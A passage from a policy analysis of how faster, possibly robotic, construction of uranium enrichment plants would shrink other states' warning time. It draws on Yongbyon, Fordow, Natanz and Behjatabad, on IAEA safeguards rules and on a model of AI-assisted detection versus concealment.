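In this example, overlapping the work saves four months, as much as doubling the speed of installation. When the work overlaps, doubling the speed saves only two more months, because the early cascades are already producing during the months that faster installation cuts.

A plant can also produce its first significant quantity at about the time that fitting out ends. If installation takes eight months, the plant reaches that amount two weeks after the last cascade is installed, or, at VERTIC's higher estimate of capacity, would reach it more than a month before. A plant that still looks unfinished from above may therefore be closer to producing a bomb's worth of material than its construction schedule suggests.

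Real plants would gain less, because a fault in the shared power or cooling stops every cascade at once, and dust or vibration from continuing work can damage machines already running. Some designs need several cascades working together to reach weapon-grade enrichment, so the first few could not reach it alone. Operators at Natanz started cascades early, but the plant still took about another year to reach a respectable output.

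### Building a second identical plant

A second plant can reuse the first one's drawings, suppliers and trained staff. China's second reprocessing plant at Jinta took about half as long to build as the first. If the same ratio applied to Yongbyon's 18 months, a second plant would have its cascades installed after nine months and produce a significant quantity after 12 to 29 months. The upper figure stays high because the long commissioning estimate comes from the Kangson annex, which was itself an addition to an established plant.

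How much the second plant gains also depends on when work on it starts. Suppose the first plant takes 18 months to build and fit out and 12 months to commission, so it runs steadily from month 30. The second takes nine months to build and, if its crew can use the lessons from the first, three months to commission. If the state waits until the first plant runs steadily, the second is ready in month 42. If it starts the second in month 18, when testing begins at the first, both are ready in month 30.

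That second schedule gives the crew nine months of test results before they need them for the new plant. Faster construction would leave less time to learn. If the first plant took 7.2 months to build and the second took half as long, the second would be fully installed only 3.6 months after testing began at the first. A fault that took six months to appear would already be built into both plants, and the state would have to repair both.

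## Warning time: when a plant is noticed and what remains

Other states had about a year's public notice of North Korea's second enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Digging began in December 2024, the IAEA described the building publicly six months later, and North Korea displayed the installed cascades almost twelve months after that. If North Korea had built the same plant on the fastest of the shortened schedules, and outsiders had still taken six months to notice it, they would have had about one month's notice. But they might have noticed a faster project sooner, and how much sooner matters almost as much to warning time as how fast robots can build.

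### Noticing, being sure and acting

Warning time is a subtraction:

warning time = time to a significant quantity − time to detection

If a plant takes 21 months from the start of work at the site to produce a significant quantity, and other states notice it six months after work starts, they have 15 months' warning. If the builders save nine months and the date of detection stays the same, the warning falls to six months. The project is 43 percent shorter, but the warning is 60 percent shorter, because all the saved time comes out of the period after detection.

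Detection here means only that someone has noticed the site and suspects what it is for. Governments usually want to be surer than that before they act, and then they have to agree on what to do:

time left to act = warning time − time to become sure − time to decide

Warning time can be negative. At Yongbyon the IAEA did not identify the new building as an enrichment plant until its report of 28 August 2026, more than twenty months after digging began and almost three months after North Korea had published photographs of the centrifuges. Even then it could not say how much the plant would produce. Dawn's *North Korea boosting ability to make nuclear arms* quotes Grossi saying that increases in production were "not easy to calculate" without a visit.

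### What the IAEA's rules provide

The IAEA usually aims to detect that declared material is missing within one month for highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, three months for spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. These goals reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into weapon components.

The one-year goal is too long if the state already has a secret enrichment plant. By Iran Watch's figures, a plant with 3,132 advanced centrifuges could turn 5 percent enriched uranium into enough material for one weapon in about a month. Checking such uranium once a year therefore makes sense only if other states can expect to notice the plant during construction. Sokolski made much the same objection to yearly checks on spent fuel, and faster construction strengthens that objection.

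States once had to give the IAEA design information for a new facility only 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's program, the agency's board asked states to provide this information as soon as they decide to build, a rule now called modified Code 3.1.

The newer rule requires notice at the decision to build, so it gives less warning the faster a state builds. The old rule requires notice 180 days before first feed, however long construction takes. Suppose a plant takes in its first uranium one month after the last cascade is installed. On the actual Yongbyon schedule, the old rule would require notice in month 13, so the newer rule gives at least 13 months more warning. On the 7.2-month schedule, it gives only a little over two months more.

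Either rule helps only if the state obeys it. Iran accepted the newer rule in 2003 and announced in 2007 that it was returning to the old one. The IAEA said Iran could not make that change on its own. Iran claimed that it decided to build Fordow in the second half of 2007, just after announcing the change. Iran applied the newer rule again under the 2015 agreement and stopped in 2021. In the June 2025 *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Grossi said that stopping was contrary to Iran's legal obligations and had significantly reduced the agency's ability to verify that Iran's program was peaceful.

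Under ordinary safeguards agreements, inspectors mostly visit declared sites. The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA introduced in 1997, requires a state to report more, including its manufacture of centrifuge parts and its long-term plans for nuclear fuel. It also lets inspectors visit places other than declared sites, often at 24 hours' notice. By June 2025, 144 states had a protocol in force, but Iran and North Korea did not.

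Even where the protocol applies, it does not quickly establish whether a state has undeclared nuclear material or activities. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of 137 states with a protocol. It was still evaluating 61 others for undeclared material or activities. For 31 states without a protocol, it could conclude only that the material they had declared was in peaceful use.

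Iran allowed this kind of access for some years. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors went to three undeclared sites, at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, and found man-made uranium particles at each. By June 2025 the agency had concluded that the sites were part of a secret, structured nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s. The particles were still there despite Iran's efforts to clean up, but inspectors collected them more than fifteen years after the program ended. Such access is better for establishing what a state has done than for catching a plant that could be ready within a year.

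### How known plants came to light

Intelligence services may know about a plant for years before anyone discloses it publicly, so the disclosure date is the latest possible date of detection. The table lists the two dates separately.

| Site | Work began | Public disclosure | Stage at disclosure | What intelligence services knew before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | About 2001 | August 2002 | Ten months before first feed in the pilot plant | American services reportedly knew of the site |
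| Fordow | About 2002 | September 2009 | Almost 27 months before first feed | Western services had found it, probably by about 2006 |
| Kangson | By 2002 | 2018 | Probably running for years | American services reportedly knew for years |
| First Yongbyon plant | April 2009 | November 2010 | Cascades installed and, according to North Korea, running | Not public |
| Second Yongbyon plant | December 2024 | June 2025 | Almost 12 months before North Korea displayed the cascades | Not public |
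| Behjatabad | December 2025 | November 2026 | Tunnelling; purpose unknown | Not public |

An Iranian exile group revealed Natanz in August 2002 but did not identify it as an enrichment plant. The public learned what the site was for four months later, in December, when the Institute for Science and International Security identified it from satellite images. Iran fed uranium into its first centrifuge there six months after that.

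At Fordow the gap between secret and public knowledge was much wider. *Summary of Report* (2019), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, says that Western intelligence found the site several years after Iran's military had handed it to the civilian atomic energy organisation, sometime after 2003. Officials later said that American intelligence first noticed unusual activity there in about 2006. The leaders of the United States, France and Britain revealed the plant on 25 September 2009. Those three governments may have had five years' warning before first feed, while everyone else had a little over two.

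Those governments were also unsure what they had found. In September 2009 the United States said it did not know whether Iran had designed Fordow to make weapon-grade uranium. According to FDD, Western intelligence did not know that the site had begun as part of the Amad Plan until Israel seized the archive in 2018. Iran changed its plans for Fordow after the plant was exposed, so the 27 months before first feed are a poor measure of how much time was left in 2009.

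North Korea gave a general warning of its first Yongbyon plant in June 2009, when it announced, two months after expelling the inspectors, that it would enrich uranium. But no public source identified the building before North Korea showed it to Hecker in November 2010. The cascades were already installed by then, so the public's warning time was only the time the plant still needed to produce a significant quantity. The public had even less warning of Kangson, which researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California first identified publicly fifteen years after its completion.

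Analysts notice new construction much faster at sites they already watch. Lewis and Lair (2025), in *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon*, wrote that the building the IAEA described in June 2025 matched one they had been monitoring. Detection was quickest for the extension that North Korea began in mid-September 2026. NK Pro, the specialist service of the news site NK News, reported it that same month, according to Zwirko (2026) in *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*. By the time Grossi told the IAEA's board about it on 18 November, the exterior had been complete for several weeks.

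Detection can take weeks at a well-known complex such as Yongbyon and years at a new site. A state that wanted to keep a plant secret would presumably choose a new site, so others may take longer than the assumed six months to notice it.

### Behjatabad: eleven months in public images

Iran is probably the country that analysts watch most closely for new tunnels, yet nobody publicly mentioned the site near Behjatabad for almost a year. The Institute for Science and International Security dates the first work there to 7–12 December 2025, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *İran'ın İsfahan ve Natanz nükleer sahaları arasında hızla yer altı tesisi inşa* (2026). The institute worked out the date afterwards from free images taken by Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites. Those images were available within days, but nobody who publishes such findings was looking there.

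*A New UGF Near Isfahan* (Lair, 2026) says construction began in January 2026 and credits a Twitter user with the discovery. The article appeared on 19 November, and the Institute's findings followed a week later. Intelligence services may have known from the beginning, but no public evidence shows whether they did.

Lair guesses that the site is for missiles because of its location and tunnel entrances, which resemble those of other Iranian bases. He expects that a missile base would later get garages and buildings for checking missiles, and says that analysts would have to reconsider if Iran finished the site without them. He estimates that the tunnels could be 150 to 200 metres deep, compared with 80 to 100 metres for Fordow. That depth makes the site harder to bomb but is little evidence of its use, since Iran wants to protect its missiles too.

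Crews first dug into the western side of the mountain but gave up after a few months. The rock from those tunnels is red, while the rock from the entrances still in use is grey and gold, and Lair suspects that the ground in the west was unsuitable. The Institute calls the project unusually fast, but it still seems to have lost time to geology, and outsiders learned something about that geology from the abandoned tunnels.

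If Behjatabad turns out to be an enrichment plant, the public will have missed the first eleven months of work on it. A project as slow as Fordow would still leave years of warning. The shortest estimate for a plant built by a robotic industry was about six months from first digging to a significant quantity, roughly enough material for one bomb, but there is little evidence for the assumptions behind that estimate. A plant that fast, at a site that went unnoticed as long as Behjatabad, would have produced that quantity about five months before anyone outside mentioned it.

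### The second Yongbyon plant on faster schedules

How much warning faster construction would remove depends on why outsiders take time to notice a plant. They may need a fixed time, such as the six months at Yongbyon, however fast the builders work. Each month cut from the project would then remove a month of warning.

Outsiders may instead need to see a particular stage of the work. Grossi said in June 2025 that the building had "dimensions and features similar to the Kangson enrichment plant", a comparison nobody could have made from the early digging alone. A roof covered the central hall by 10 April, four months after the first image of digging and two months before the IAEA spoke. If outsiders always noticed a plant two months after its roof was on, a crew building five times as fast would have the roof on in 0.8 months, and outsiders would notice the plant 2.8 months after digging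 began.

The table applies both assumptions to the shortened schedules. The last two columns add the 3 to 20 months that commissioning and accumulation might take.

| Schedule | Cascades installed after | Months left until then, noticed after 6 months | Months left until then, noticed 2 months after the roof | Warning time, noticed after 6 months | Warning time, noticed 2 months after the roof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
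| As built | 18 months | 12 | 12 | 15–32 | 15–32 |
| Building five times as fast | 13.2 months | 7.2 | 10.4 | 10.2–27.2 | 13.4–30.4 |
| Fitting out also twice as fast | 7.2 months | 1.2 | 4.4 | 4.2–21.2 | 7.4–24.4 |

If outsiders always take six months to notice a plant, cutting the construction schedule by 60 percent cuts the time left before the cascades are in place by 90 percent, from twelve months to about one. If they recognise the building from its roof, they still have more than four months. Neither assumption is right everywhere. In the fastest case, a fixed six-month delay means the finished shell would stand for almost five months before anyone remarked on it. That is hard to believe at Yongbyon, which has many observers, but easy to believe at a site as little watched as Behjatabad.

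Assuming that outsiders discover a plant when they see its roof also changes which kind of speed matters. Building five times as fast would shorten their warning by only 1.6 months, because they would see the roof sooner too. Fitting out the plant twice as fast would shorten it by six months, because that work happens indoors and discovery would come no sooner. Robots that install pipes and cables, which barely exist yet, would reduce warning at a watched site more than the robotic excavators already in use.

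The totals depend heavily on how long commissioning takes. If the sixteen-month lag at the Kangson annex had technical causes and is typical, other states would have more than 20 months of warning even on the fastest schedule. If North Korea can start a plant almost at once, they would have four to seven months. They could not tell which case applied, so a cautious government would have to plan for the shorter time.

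### Why the building stage matters so much

Overhead images reveal the most about an enrichment plant while it is being built. At Yongbyon, holes in the ground showed the building's outline, the steel frame showed that it had two storeys, and the security wall suggested that it was important. Once the roof was on, CSIS had to judge progress from vehicles, people and unidentified objects outside. Faster construction shortens the period when overhead images are most informative.

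A simple model shows the effect. If an analyst has a chance p of recognising a plant each time he or she looks at the site, the chance of having recognised it after n looks is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose an analyst looks at a site once a month and has a 20 percent chance of noticing the plant each time. If building takes six months, the chance of noticing it before it is finished is 74 percent. If building takes five weeks, there may be only one look, and the chance is 20 percent. Looking every week would raise that to 67 percent. In practice the gain from extra looks is smaller because the looks are not independent. An analyst who has dismissed a site as a warehouse will probably dismiss it again.

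Satellite images also remain in archives. In *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso laid images of the buried hall at Natanz under construction, some twenty years earlier, over images taken after the American strike, and concluded that the bombs had probably entered the hall. Lair assembled daily images of the Behjatabad site into a film. A satellite that passes every day has about 35 chances to photograph even a five-week building stage, less the cloudy days. But analysts search the archive only after something has made them suspicious.

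#### Faster building may be easier to notice

Doing the same work in less time makes a site busier. If a plant needed 9,000 truckloads (an invented figure), deliveries would average 50 a day over 180 days, or 250 a day over 36 days. Workers, machines and stacked materials would also be packed more densely, equipment orders would come closer together, and a large power supply would have to be ready sooner.

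Unusual purchases have often revealed secret programs, and AI may make such purchases easier to find. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes intelligence agencies using software to search trade, financial and shipping records for illicit buying. The IAEA is applying machine learning to its own monitoring. Software can also compare every new large building in a country with the last week's images, which no team of people could do. At Behjatabad, that might have shortened the delay from eleven months to a few weeks.

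Finding new buildings is easier than knowing what they are for. Suppose software examines 10,000 buildings, one of which is an enrichment plant. If it has a 90 percent chance of catching the plant and wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary buildings, it will raise about 100 false alarms. A team could check 100 sites in a few weeks, so using the software would still be much better than not looking. But the checking would take longer if each site needed better images or information from inside. Allison and Herzog say early trials combining heat images with AI are promising, though software cannot yet detect nuclear sites reliably by itself.

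Fast construction would stop being a useful sign if robots made it normal. A factory built in five weeks would attract attention today, but might not in a country where most factories were built that quickly. AI will probably shorten the time it takes to notice plants above ground where images are taken often, but it is much less clear that it will shorten the time it takes to be sure what is inside them.

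### A model of AI against detection

Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of this contest. For 2025, they assign a score of 20 to technology that helps a state acquire nuclear weapons in secret and 50 to technology that helps others detect the attempt. The secrecy score grows along an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling of 120. The detection score rises in jumps, by 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis.

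The difference between the scores sets the chance of detection. It is roughly even when the scores are equal, approaches certainty when detection is well ahead, and never falls below 10 percent. The model assumes 0.05 secret attempts a year, or one every twenty years, based on about ten technically capable states that each have a 0.5 percent chance of trying in any year. Then

expected undetected attempts = attempts per year × chance that each escapes detection, added up over ten years

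The scenarios differ in how fast the first score grows. Allison and Herzog also test a "moonshot", an early and costly program that makes detection more accurate and raises it by 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six. In another variation, states become up to four times as likely to try once they see that detection has fallen far behind.

| Growth of technology that helps proliferators | Doubling time | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary detection, more states tempted | Moonshot, more states tempted |
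|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 0.17 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

The figures are the expected numbers of undetected attempts in ten years. The worst case, 1.44, corresponds to a 76 percent chance of at least one undetected attempt. The moonshot almost removes the risk when the technology grows slowly and at least halves it in the middle case. In the fast case, it makes hardly any difference unless more states are tempted to try.

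That last result follows largely from the scores chosen. The moonshot raises detection to 82 at most, while the proliferators' score approaches 120 and must overtake detection if it grows fast enough. With a doubling time of seven months, the proliferators pass the starting score of 50 after about thirteen months. Allison and Herzog call the ceiling a stylised stand-in for physical limits and offer the model as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast. Someone who expected AI to help detection as much as concealment could choose other scores and get the opposite result.

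One of Allison and Herzog's sensitivity results also looks wrong. They report that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent halves the risk in the fastest cases. In their equations, the risk is proportional to one minus that minimum, which would fall from 0.90 to 0.85, reducing the risk by about 6 percent. This matters because they recommend raising the minimum as one of the most effective policies.

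Their advice to improve detection early is sounder. They find that when the other side's technology is growing fast, making an improvement two years earlier reduces the risk more than making it twice as large. They also propose limits on the spread of powerful AI models, security assurances for states that might be tempted to seek nuclear weapons, and built-in ways to audit manufacturing machines, which would extend to automated factories.

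The model does not include how long construction takes. It treats an attempt as either detected or not, so finding a plant a week before it produces its first significant quantity counts the same as finding it at groundbreaking. Its scores are also mainly about AI as a substitute for experts, with little about robots on building sites. The model is evidence about whether others would notice a program at all, and how useful that discovery would be then depends on construction speed.

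### What responses need in time

Past responses to suspected nuclear sites have often taken longer than the shortest warning times in these calculations. The examples in the table each had their own circumstances, and their intervals start from different events.

| Response | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection with the state's consent | Fordow, 2009 | About a month after disclosure |
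| Inspection after a refusal | Two undeclared Iranian sites, 2020 | About seven months after the request |
| Negotiated inspection | Kumchang-ri, North Korea, 1998–99 | About nine months after the suspicion became public |
| Negotiated suspension | Natanz, 2002–03 | Fourteen months after exposure |
| New UN sanctions | Iran, 2009–10 | Almost nine months after Fordow's disclosure |
| Military strike | Al-Kibar, Syria, 2007 | About six months after Israel reportedly obtained photographs from inside |

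Inspection is usually the quickest way to become sure, provided the state agrees. At Fordow, even a one-month wait made it harder to prove what the plant was for. According to FDD, inspectors arriving in late October 2009 found Iran stripping the pipework out of one of the two halls, and by their second visit two weeks later it was all gone. Several of them suspected that the hall had been meant for weapon-grade uranium but could no longer prove it. If a state refuses, inspection may never happen. Iran has still not let anyone see the enrichment plant it declared at Isfahan in June 2025.

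Diplomacy takes months at least, and usually needs some pressure behind it. The talks that followed Fordow's exposure took four years to reach an interim agreement. Sanctions are also slow, because they work by denying a project foreign goods. Albright and colleagues judged in November 2025 that Iran would have to import a great deal of sanctioned equipment to rebuild its enrichment program, and that the restored UN sanctions reduced its chances of getting it. Sanctions would do little in the time available against a plant whose equipment had already been stockpiled.

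A government with a plan and a target can strike quickly, but deciding to strike takes longer. American intelligence was confident in 2007 that the building at Al-Kibar was a reactor but had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program, and President George W. Bush declined to bomb it. Israel then bombed it. Bombing may not be able to destroy some targets. In November 2026 President Donald Trump said that the United States would "definitely hit" Pickaxe Mountain if American attacks on Iran resumed, Cook reports. Analysts doubt that even the largest conventional bombs could destroy the site.

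Bombing also affects warning time by changing both how long a state needs to produce a significant quantity and how long others take to notice the plant. Five months after the strikes of June 2025, Albright and colleagues found that Iran seemed unable to enrich uranium in any significant way, so it needed longer to produce a significant quantity. But Iran has kept inspectors away from the bombed sites since the strikes, and others will probably take longer to notice whatever it builds next.

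Warning is of little use to states with no good response, as the North Korean case shows. Other governments knew about the second Yongbyon plant for a year before the cascades appeared. The United States said in June 2026 that it was "gravely concerned", according to Davenport, and in September the IAEA's members passed a resolution expressing "growing concern", as The Korea Times reports. North Korea finished the building, installed the machines and started another extension.

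For a country without nuclear weapons, a warning of four to seven months would leave time for little more than an inspection the state accepted or a strike prepared in advance. Governments would be under pressure to act before they were sure. American officials negotiated for months to see inside Kumchang-ri. With only four months' warning, they would have had to decide before inspectors went in and found no nuclear plant.
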